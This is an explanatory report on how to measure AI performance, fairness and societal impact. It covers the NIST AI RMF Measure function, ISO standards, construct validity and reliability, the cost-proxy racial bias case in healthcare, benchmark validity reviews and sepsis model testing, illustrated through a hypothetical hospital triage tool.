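# Measuring AI Performance, Fairness and Societal Impact: Methods and Evidence

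## What voluntary AI risk frameworks ask organisations to measure

Measuring an AI system means gathering evidence about how well it does its job, which groups of people it serves less well, and how it affects society once people rely on it. Some organisations do this because a law or contract requires it. Many others follow a voluntary risk framework, which is a published set of practices for finding, judging and reducing the harm a technology might cause. Organisations are not fined for ignoring a voluntary framework, and they may adopt only parts of it.

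The main American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released in January 2023 under a 2020 act of Congress. The framework defines an AI system as any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, which includes credit-scoring models as well as chatbots. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Those consequences can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment, so the measurement NIST has in mind covers much more than test scores.

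### From naming risks to acting on them

NIST's AI RMF has four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation's policies, its training, and who is responsible for what. Under Map, the organisation describes one system in its setting and names the ways it could help or hurt people. Under Measure, it assesses the risks it has named, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the functions as neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence, though NIST expects most users to start with Govern, move on to Map, and revisit the functions as they learn more. For measurement, the link between Map and Measure matters most, because a risk that nobody names under Map will probably never get a metric.

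In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to buy a triage tool for its emergency department. The tool uses the notes and vital signs that a nurse records at arrival to flag patients who are likely to need intensive care within 24 hours, so that a doctor sees them sooner. A vendor built the tool and trained it on records from other hospitals.

Under Govern, the hospital adds the tool to its inventory of AI systems, names an executive who takes responsibility for it, writes down who may overrule it, and prepares a fallback for the day the vendor's service fails. Under Map it writes a description of the tool's purpose and users, a statement of how much risk it will tolerate, a note on what the tool cannot know, and a register of possible impacts with a likelihood and a magnitude for each. The register might have four entries:

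- The tool misses a patient who then deteriorates in the waiting room.
- It raises so many false alarms that staff stop looking at them.
- It works less well for patients who speak little English, because nurses write shorter notes about them.
- It fails without warning when the hospital changes its record software.

The hospital uses these papers to make a first decision about whether to go ahead, and it may well decide not to. NIST also asks organisations to consider alternatives that don't involve AI, such as another triage nurse.

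### Choosing methods, and listing what goes unmeasured

The Measure function has 22 subcategories in four categories. The first, Measure 1, covers choosing methods. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation picks metrics for the risks on its register, starting with the most significant. A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number. The hospital would start with the risk of missing a patient. The terms needed to measure that risk apply to any system that sorts people into two groups.

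Suppose the hospital runs the tool on 10,000 past visits and compares its flags with what happened to the patients.

| | Patient needed intensive care | Patient did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool flagged the patient** | True positive: 400 | False positive: 950 |
| **Tool did not flag the patient** | False negative: 100 | True negative: 8,550 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients needing intensive care whom the tool flagged: 400 / (400 + 100) = 80%. The other 20% is the false negative rate.
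- **False positive rate** is the share of patients not needing intensive care whom the tool flagged anyway: 950 / (950 + 8,550) = 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged patients who did need intensive care: 400 / (400 + 950) = 30%.
- **Base rate** is the share of all patients who needed intensive care, whatever the tool did: 500 / 10,000 = 5%.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the software:

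precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the vendor tested the tool at a referral centre where one patient in five needs intensive care, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. The vendor could truthfully report that figure, but at the hospital, where 5% of patients need intensive care, seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

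Under the second half of Measure 1.1, arguably the most useful sentence in the function, organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the companion Playbook of suggested actions, adds that they should justify each omission and list the metrics they considered but did not use. Without this record, someone reading the hospital's file a year later cannot tell a risk that staff tested and found small from one that nobody looked at. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

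The hospital's list might begin with the tool's sensitivity for patients who speak little English, which the hospital cannot yet compute because its record system has no field for language. It might also include the risk that nurses' own judgement weakens after years of relying on flags, which no test before purchase could detect, and the quality of the vendor's training data, if the vendor declines to describe it. NIST includes this last problem among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because a developer may not disclose the metrics it used, and those metrics may not match the ones its customer needs. In July 2026 NIST released draft guidance and templates for the documents that AI developers publish about their systems, and took comments until 16 September. If the vendor filled in such a template, the hospital's list might be shorter. However, the hospital could meet the requirement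 with a justification as weak as "not feasible", because nobody outside the hospital has to accept it.

The other two subcategories cover how the metrics are maintained and who does the assessment. Measure 1.2 has the organisation regularly review whether its metrics still suit the system and whether its controls work, using reports of errors and of effects on communities. Measure 1.3 has it bring in independent assessors, or at least internal experts who did not build the system. The organisation also consults users and affected communities, but only as far as its own risk tolerance makes necessary, which leaves it considerable discretion. The Playbook also suggests examining whether the testers have an incentive to find problems. In the hospital, the manager who championed the purchase has no such incentive, so the quality department or an outside statistician would be a better choice.

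### Evaluating the system

Measure 2 is the longest category, with 13 subcategories that roughly follow the order of NIST's list of what makes an AI system trustworthy. Such a system gives valid and reliable results, is safe, and withstands attacks and mishaps. It is also accountable and transparent, its users can understand its output, it protects privacy, and its makers manage harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. It calls the work of checking a system TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation).

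Under Measure 2.1, the organisation records its test data, metrics and tools so that others could repeat the test. Under Measure 2.2, it protects people who take part in evaluations, as research rules require, and makes sure they resemble the population the system will serve. Under Measure 2.3, it shows how the system performs in conditions close to those of real use, and under Measure 2.4, it monitors the system in operation. Measure 2.5 covers validity and reliability, including the limits beyond which the results no longer hold. It also covers what NIST calls construct validity, meaning evidence that an indicator measures the concept it stands for. In the hospital, admission to intensive care stands for urgency, but it may be a poor indicator on nights when the unit has no free beds.

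The hospital could cover most of this with a silent trial. For eight weeks, the tool scores every arriving patient but shows its flags to nobody, and afterwards the hospital compares the flags with the outcomes. The test report includes a table like the one above, a margin of uncertainty around each rate, and a list of differences between the trial and real use. One large difference is that doctors will act on the flags after launch, which changes what happens to flagged patients and therefore the data.

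Under Measure 2.6, the organisation shows that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. For example, if a blood pressure reading is missing, a triage tool should show "no score" rather than a low score, which a busy nurse will read as reassurance. Measure 2.7 covers security, for which the Playbook suggests red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. Measures 2.8 to 2.10 cover transparency and accountability, explanation, and privacy. The hospital's paperwork for Measures 2.7 to 2.10 would include a security test report, a privacy assessment and a one-page guide telling clinicians what a flag does and doesn't mean.

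Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias. Under the Playbook, an organisation first identifies the kind of harm, such as a service that works less well for some people, and the groups it might affect, including people who belong to several of them at once. It then quantifies the harm and looks for differences that matter in context. NIST suggests using a general fairness metric where one fits, together with custom metrics that the organisation develops with the affected communities. The organisation then defines how large a difference it will accept and what it will do if the difference grows. The hospital would at least report sensitivity separately by age, sex and ethnicity. Reporting a figure for each group instead of a single average is called disaggregated evaluation.

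Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact, mainly energy, water and greenhouse gas emissions. A hospital that buys finished software will probably have to rely on the vendor for these figures or list them as unmeasured. Under Measure 2.13, the organisation evaluates whether this testing worked. Its Playbook entry warns that people can game metrics, oversimplify them or come to rely on them in unplanned ways.

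Under these 13 subcategories, an organisation is to *demonstrate* performance, validity and safety, but only to evaluate, examine or assess security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact, and then document the results. A hospital that found the tool's sensitivity to be 85% for men and 65% for women would meet the wording of Measure 2.11 by documenting the difference, even if it did nothing else. Any pressure to act on the finding has to come from the Manage function, the hospital's own risk tolerance or discrimination law.

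### Tracking risks and checking the measurement

Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time. Under Measure 3.1, the organisation assigns people to track known risks and notice new ones. Measure 3.2 covers risks that current techniques cannot measure well, so it applies to the entries on the hospital's list of omissions. The hospital might have its clerks start recording each patient's language, and after a year it could calculate the sensitivity it could not calculate at the start. Under Measure 3.3, users and affected people can report problems and appeal against results, and the organisation incorporates those reports into its metrics. For the hospital, this means a risk register with an owner and a review date for each entry, a button for nurses to mark wrong flags, and a way for patients to complain.

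Under Measure 4, the organisation checks its measurements against the knowledge of people who work with the system. It chooses methods that suit the setting where the system runs (4.1), asks domain experts whether the results show the system performing as intended (4.2), and uses consultation and field data to identify where performance has improved or declined (4.3).

The triage tool shows why this is worth doing. At the first annual review, the nurses remark that the tool mostly flags patients they had already rushed through. The hospital goes back to its 500 patients who needed intensive care. Nurses had marked 380 of them as urgent without the tool, and the tool flagged 370 of those. It flagged only 30 of the 120 patients the nurses had not marked as urgent. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 25% among the patients for whom a flag could have made a difference. The original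 test report was accurate, but the hospital had chosen a measure that did not show what it wanted to know, and it discovered this only because of the nurses' remark.

Measures 1.2 and 2.13 and most of Measure 4 are essentially the same check on whether the metrics are any good, so a small organisation could reasonably cover them in a single yearly meeting.

In Manage, the hospital uses the results to decide whether the tool achieves its purpose and should go into use. It also chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each serious risk. In its decision memo, it might specify that the tool can move a patient up the queue but never down. Three more documents cover the remaining risks, the person who can switch the tool off, and the plan for monitoring the tool and telling staff and patients about errors.

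### Who decides what is good enough

NIST never tells the hospital whether a sensitivity of 80% is acceptable. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so two hospitals could follow every subcategory, obtain identical results and reach opposite decisions. NIST also acknowledges that measuring a trade-off between two goals does not settle how to resolve it.

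There are decent reasons for this. No single error rate suits both a triage tool and a spam filter, and regulators in some sectors already set their own limits, which NIST tells organisations to follow. Companies also like the freedom. In a comment to the White House, the manufacturer Schneider Electric argued that letting developers and users of AI assess their own risks gives them the flexibility to manage each use case appropriately. The comment was included in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's AI measurement division.

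Organisations set their own pass marks and usually want their systems to pass. If the hospital sets its tolerance at 75% after seeing the 80% result, it has formally complied but learned nothing. The Playbook partly addresses this by having organisations define acceptable limits for performance and the correction they will make when a system falls outside them. A hospital that set its limit at 85% before the silent trial would have to explain the shortfall, at least internally. NIST does set one limit of its own, which is that development and deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. However, the organisation still judges whether those conditions apply.

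NIST acknowledged in 2023 that using the AI RMF alone will not give organisations the right incentives. It also wrote that the framework may not yet readily apply in some settings because nobody has worked out how much risk to tolerate there. It left it to future evaluations to establish whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

### The ISO standards and AI Verify

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, covers similar ground to the AI RMF but allows for certification by an outside auditor. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. The organisation decides what to monitor, how and how often, keeps the evidence, audits itself and reports to its top management. It must also assess the risks of its AI systems and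 their consequences for individuals and society. A certificate would therefore show a patient that the hospital has a process for measuring its triage tool, but not whether the tool's sensitivity is 80% or 40%.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on one part of that process, the impact assessment. An organisation using it describes the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, its data and setting, the people it affects, and the likely benefits and harms. The resulting document is more like the hospital's Map documents than its test report.

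Singapore's AI Verify comes closer to a measuring instrument. The Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 as a software toolkit with a set of process checks. The software tests a model for fairness, robustness and explainability, and the organisation answers questions about what software cannot test, such as human oversight. The original toolkit is for models that classify or predict, and Singapore later added a separate one, Project Moonshot, for large language models. AI Verify produces a report but, like the AI RMF, sets no ethical pass mark. Running the technical tests requires access to the model, which a hospital buying from a vendor may not get.

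### A framework under revision

Version 1.0 is still the current text of the AI RMF, but NIST is rewriting it. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but in America's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 the White House told it to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A notice at the head of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now confirms this.

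The administration justifies the instruction on free speech grounds. The plan places it in a passage arguing that government policy should not interfere with expression, and that the AI systems the government buys should reflect objective truth and not "social engineering agendas". Critics object that the words refer to real harms. A hiring model can discriminate whether or not a federal document mentions equity, and organisations that take the omission as a signal may stop testing for discrimination.

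Read literally, the instruction leaves most of the Measure function unchanged, because none of the 22 subcategories contains any of the three terms. The clearest target is Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. Measure 2.11, on fairness, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, cover related topics without using the terms, so whether they stay depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction.

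NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the revised framework by early December 2026. In March, NIST (2026) listed the revision as future work in a presentation to its advisory committee, and in August its website still described it as in progress. The Playbook will have to wait until the framework is finished. Meanwhile, NIST has kept adding to the old version through profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology or sector. Its status page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The framework's text is also becoming less suited to current AI. Schlenoff told his audience in 2026 that governance approaches designed for predictive AI are "brittle" when organisations apply them to agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human instruction, and that no consensus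 standards for agents existed yet.

Since September 2026, US agencies have called AI "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though its menu still lists the AI Risk Management Framework by its old name. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop held in May, before the name changed. The term does not imply unusual capability, and a guide for bank examiners from the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, applies it to the software that banks use for credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

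## Choosing a metric and checking what it measures

The 80% sensitivity in the hospital's test report was calculated correctly, but nurses had already caught most of the patients it counted. A larger sample would not have fixed that. Social scientists have long faced the same difficulty in measuring what they intend to, because they study properties, such as ideology and socioeconomic status, that nobody can observe directly. They call such a property a construct, and their methods for checking whether a score measures it carry over to AI fairly well.

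### From an idea to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a social science problem. It divides measurement into four levels, a scheme adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Suppose, for example, that the hospital is also considering a chatbot that answers patients' questions about new symptoms, and wants to know whether it gives helpful medical advice.

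At first the hospital has only a background concept, which is everything people might mean by that phrase. A worried parent probably wants a quick and kind answer. An emergency doctor may care more about keeping people with colds at home. The hospital's lawyers may care more about making sure that nobody with chest pain stays there.

The hospital then narrows this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the idea to things somebody can observe. It might decide that a reply is helpful if it recommends the right level of care (stay at home, see a doctor this week, or come in now), names the warning signs that should change the plan, and is clear enough for the patient to repeat the plan back. Wallach and colleagues call such observable features indicators. The definition must also specify how the indicators combine into one score, and the ranking of two products can depend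 on it:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the right level of care | 98% | 80% |
| Names the warning signs | 70% | 85% |
| Patient can repeat the plan | 70% | 85% |
| Score as a plain average | 79% | 83% |
| Score if a reply with the wrong level of care gets zero | 78% | 72% |

The last row assumes that a chatbot's failures on the three indicators are unrelated. Chatbot B wins on the plain average but loses under the stricter rule. More data could not settle which rule is right, because the rules reflect different views of what makes advice helpful. Patients and nurses can join that debate without knowing statistics if someone has written down the definition of helpful advice.

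Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the test. They point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, whose creators defined stereotypes only loosely. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own definitions, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

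In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach find the same confusion in disputes about fairness, such as the one over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues showed that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and that arguing about values in mathematical terms made the debate less accessible to the people the software affects most.

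The third level is the measurement instrument, which is the whole procedure for producing scores. For the chatbot, it might consist of 300 questions from the hospital's phone line, two doctors, a scoring guide with examples, and the spreadsheet that adds up the marks. The resulting scores, called measurements, are the fourth level. AI evaluators usually have to choose their own test data too, so they should state which population it represents, since a score based on 300 calls from adults is weak evidence about advice for children.

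### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E, and defines

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

With a reliability of 0.5, half of the variance in scores is noise. Averaging several measurements reduces that noise. If one measurement has reliability ρ, the average of k equally reliable ones has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so the hospital could raise reliability from 0.5 with one doctor's marks to 0.8 by averaging the marks of four doctors.

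Jacobs and Wallach give an example of low reliability. Some US school districts use statistical models to estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

When people or language models grade an AI system's output, reliability depends on how much the graders agree, but raw agreement can overstate it. Suppose two doctors each judge that 90% of a chatbot's replies recommend the right level of care, and they agree on 86% of the replies. If they marked replies at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and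 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Many researchers skip this correction. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban picked the papers partly to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Caban also proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a more general statistic related to kappa: 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when a score decides whether a system goes into use. By standards like these, the two doctors need a better scoring guide.

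Good agreement is still not enough, because graders who share a misconception will agree with one another perfectly.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct for the intended use. Because validity depends on the use, the same medical quiz could be valid for deciding which chatbots to try out but invalid for deciding which one may advise patients unsupervised. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and describe seven kinds of evidence for it, four of which matter most to the hospital.

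Content evidence concerns whether the test covers the construct. The hospital would show doctors and patients its definition and questions and ask what is missing. Wallach and colleagues imagine doing this for a measure of text that demeans social groups. In their example, disabled people point out that the definition leaves out calling them "inspirational".

For convergent evidence, the hospital compares its scores with those from another, already validated measure of the same construct, such as ratings by the experienced nurses who run its phone line. The teacher model also did badly on this check, giving a low score to Sarah Wysocki, whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all rated her highly. However, agreement with a measure that has the same flaw is weak evidence. For example, Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to match those of other tools that also count arrests as crimes.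 The hospital should also check discriminant validity. If the scores mostly follow the length of the reply, they probably measure length.

Predictive evidence links scores to outcomes outside the test. If the scores are valid, patients who received low-scoring replies should go to the emergency department a few days later with a problem the chatbot missed more often than patients who received high-scoring ones.

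Consequential evidence is about what happens once people use the scores. If the hospital penalises only advice that is too relaxed, the vendor has a reason to make the chatbot tell everyone to go to the emergency department. Jacobs and Wallach report that teacher scores encouraged teaching to the test, a problem that affects any metric used as a target.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises two main ways a test can lose validity, as described by the psychologist Samuel Messick. The first is construct under-representation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. The hospital's test would do this if it checked the chatbot's facts but not whether patients understood them. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something outside the construct, such as when a chatbot gives the right advice but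 loses marks for using the wrong file format.

Irrelevant factors can also make a test too easy. Caban cites an analysis in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. The triage test had a milder version of this problem, because it gave full credit for the obvious cases.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose chatbot A has scored 78% and the hospital wants to launch it. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument with four inferences, each of which needs its own evidence:

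1. **Scoring**, from the replies to the 78%. The doctors must have applied the guide correctly and consistently.
2. **Generalisation**, from these 300 questions to all questions of the same kind. This depends on how the hospital picked them and on sampling error.
3. **Extrapolation**, from test questions to real patients, who leave out symptoms, ask follow-up questions and stop reading halfway.
4. **Decision**, from expected performance to a launch. The hospital needs to know how good the existing phone line is, how much harm a wrong answer does, and who will notice one.

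Most AI evaluation concerns the first two. Extrapolation is usually harder to support, particularly when developers test agents on simulated customers. Caban reports a study in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, and was lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

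Caban also suggests that losses multiply along the chain. If task design preserves 70% of the valid signal, simulation 80% and grading 75%, the final score preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban calls this a heuristic rather than a theorem and could not quantify the grading stage for any of the benchmarks examined, so there is no sound basis for quoting such a percentage for a real test. Still, the example illustrates how three fairly good stages can together provide weak support for a decision.

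### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known failure of a proxy in AI comes from American healthcare. Many US health systems use commercial software to find candidates for programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to one such algorithm, with its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

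The health system wanted the programme to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so it assumed these were the sickest patients. Sickness is also hard to summarise, so the algorithm's maker used medical costs as a proxy. The algorithm predicted each patient's total costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The health system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

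The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

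Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, and to how doctors and the health system treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating what would happen if sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier white patients above it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

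They then tested whether the choice of label, the outcome a model learns to predict, was the cause. They trained three new models in the same way on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. In the top 3% of scores, 14.1% of patients were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

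Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If they had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a version that predicted a combination of costs and flare-ups, and PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that it reduced bias by 84%. That figure refers to excess illness among Black patients at a given score, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains, so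 it does not show whether anyone received better care.

Ordinary testing would have missed the problem, because held-out data has the same cost label as the training data. Jacobs and Wallach show that several validity checks would have pointed to it. Cost reflects access to care as well as illness, which is a failure of content validity. The low share of Black patients among those selected was suspicious in a country where Black people have worse health on average. The scores also did not predict health equally well for both groups, which is a failure of predictive validity.

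The number of diagnosed conditions is a better label, but it probably understates illness among people who had trouble getting care, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. Comparing several labels is safer than relying on one, and it need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels using records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

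### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models, and the benchmarks often have ambitious names like "reasoning" or "safety". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well benchmark creators justify such names. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445.

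About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 39% drew at least some of their items from readily available data, which can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator contains small numbers, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model handles large ones.

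The review excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse than the ones it covered. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52.

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by their documentation, whereas Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, and that order should differ from a reasoning benchmark's.

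Benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning ranked models similarly, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. These capability benchmarks therefore seem to measure one general ability. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often agreed weakly within their own group, with many correlations close to zero or negative. The scoring method also mattered, since benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks of the same concept did.

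The clearest individual case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model with a gender bias may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. An improvement in BBQ accuracy may therefore just mean that a new model reasons better, yet this is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

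Weak agreement between benchmarks does not always mean that one of them is bad. Desai and colleagues say that bias may be several different things, in which case two good tests of it could disagree. Some safety tests also passed. Benchmarks for over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, measured something clearly distinct from both refusal and general capability.

### Whether imperfect benchmarks are still useful

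Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the evidence Bean and colleagues found missing in their review makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". They worry that companies use poorly supported scores in advertisements, journalists repeat them, and regulators may come to rely on them.

In the review, 53% of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmarks were valid, so the claim that most benchmarks have no such evidence is slightly too strong. The 53% is a generous count because it includes papers whose only evidence was an argument that the benchmark's design was realistic. A benchmark whose validity has not been tested may still be a good one.

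Defenders of current practice reply that the tests mostly work. Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which is better, and a score can rank models correctly while exaggerating how good both are. This view has a respectable tradition behind it. Peh and colleagues note that early psychologists considered a test valid for whatever it predicted and worried little about what it measured.

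Desai and colleagues' results partly support the defenders. Capability benchmarks mostly agree, so a buyer who wants the generally stronger model can probably use any of several and reach the same answer. The rankings were also mostly similar when a different laboratory ran the tests. On ten benchmarks, they correlated at 0.74 on average with those from HELM, an earlier large evaluation project, though only three models appeared in both. On four other benchmarks, where a different prompting style affected the format of the answers, the correlation was 0.25.

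The defence is much weaker for safety and bias, where benchmarks with the same label can rank models differently. It also fails for decisions that depend on an absolute level of performance, such as whether a chatbot is safe enough to advise patients, because the better of two models may still be dangerous.

In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, the choice between three models nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, even though the models' predictions were highly correlated and each predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well. A further weakness of the defenders' standard is that it would accept any of the three. Two metrics can give similar results for most people but different results for those near the cut-off, who are the people the decision affects.

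It seems reasonable to use a poorly validated benchmark to draw up a shortlist, but to require much better evidence before relying on it for anything else. Wallach and colleagues also want stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, though they admit that nobody has a definitive answer to how much validity is enough.

### A record for each metric

Wallach and colleagues recommend that every measurement come with a description of the systematised concept, the instrument and the checks on validity. Bean and colleagues offer a longer checklist for benchmarks, and suggest that authors publish it with a reason for each item they skipped. NIST's Playbook adds the metrics that an organisation considered and did not use. A hospital could fit all of this on one page. For the triage tool, after the nurses' remark, it might read:

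| Entry | Triage tool |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the tool find patients who need intensive care and whom nurses would not have marked as urgent? |
| Definition | Admission to intensive care within 24 hours of arrival |
| Known gaps | Misses patients who needed a bed when the unit was full |
| Metric and result | Sensitivity among patients not marked as urgent: 30 of 120, or 25% |
| Data | 10,000 past visits to this hospital |
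| Reliability | Two clinicians separately check a sample of records; kappa reported |
| Validity evidence | Nurses and doctors reviewed the definition; no evidence yet on whether flags change what doctors do |
| Permitted use | Deciding whether to keep the tool as a second check, but not whether to reduce nursing staff |
| Rejected: overall sensitivity (80%) | Mostly counts patients whom nurses had already caught |
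| Rejected: accuracy (89.5%) | A tool that flagged nobody would score 95% |
| Rejected: vendor's precision (67%) | Comes from a hospital where four times as many patients need intensive care |
| Owner and review date | Quality department; yearly, or when the record software changes |

The hospital should keep the rejected metrics in its record because all three are true, look better than 25%, and could be brought back a year later by a vendor or a hopeful manager. It should also date each entry so that a later reader can tell whether it chose the metric before or after seeing the results.

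## Measuring performance on test data

Once the hospital has chosen a metric, it can test the tool. The hospital defines what the tool must do and for which patients, collects cases, decides what result it will accept, runs the tool on the cases, scores the output, and estimates how much of the score could be due to chance.

Suppose the hospital is considering a second tool, which would warn staff when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals already use such software because patients do better when treatment starts early.

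### Setting up the test

The claim that a model "predicts sepsis" is too vague to test, because experts define sepsis in several ways. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, depending on the definition. The hospital should pick the definition its doctors would act on. It should also specify how long before diagnosis a warning has to come, because a warning ten minutes before is of little use.

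The test set should resemble the patients the tool will be used on, so the hospital includes every adult who arrives over some period. That period should come after the one the training data came from. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on visits from the first five months of 2023 and tested it on visits from March to August 2024.

The hospital should also count the patients it leaves out of the test. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, advises customers to ignore its sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed that advice at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. Their results don't measure how well the model performs on those patients, who will still come to the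 emergency department.

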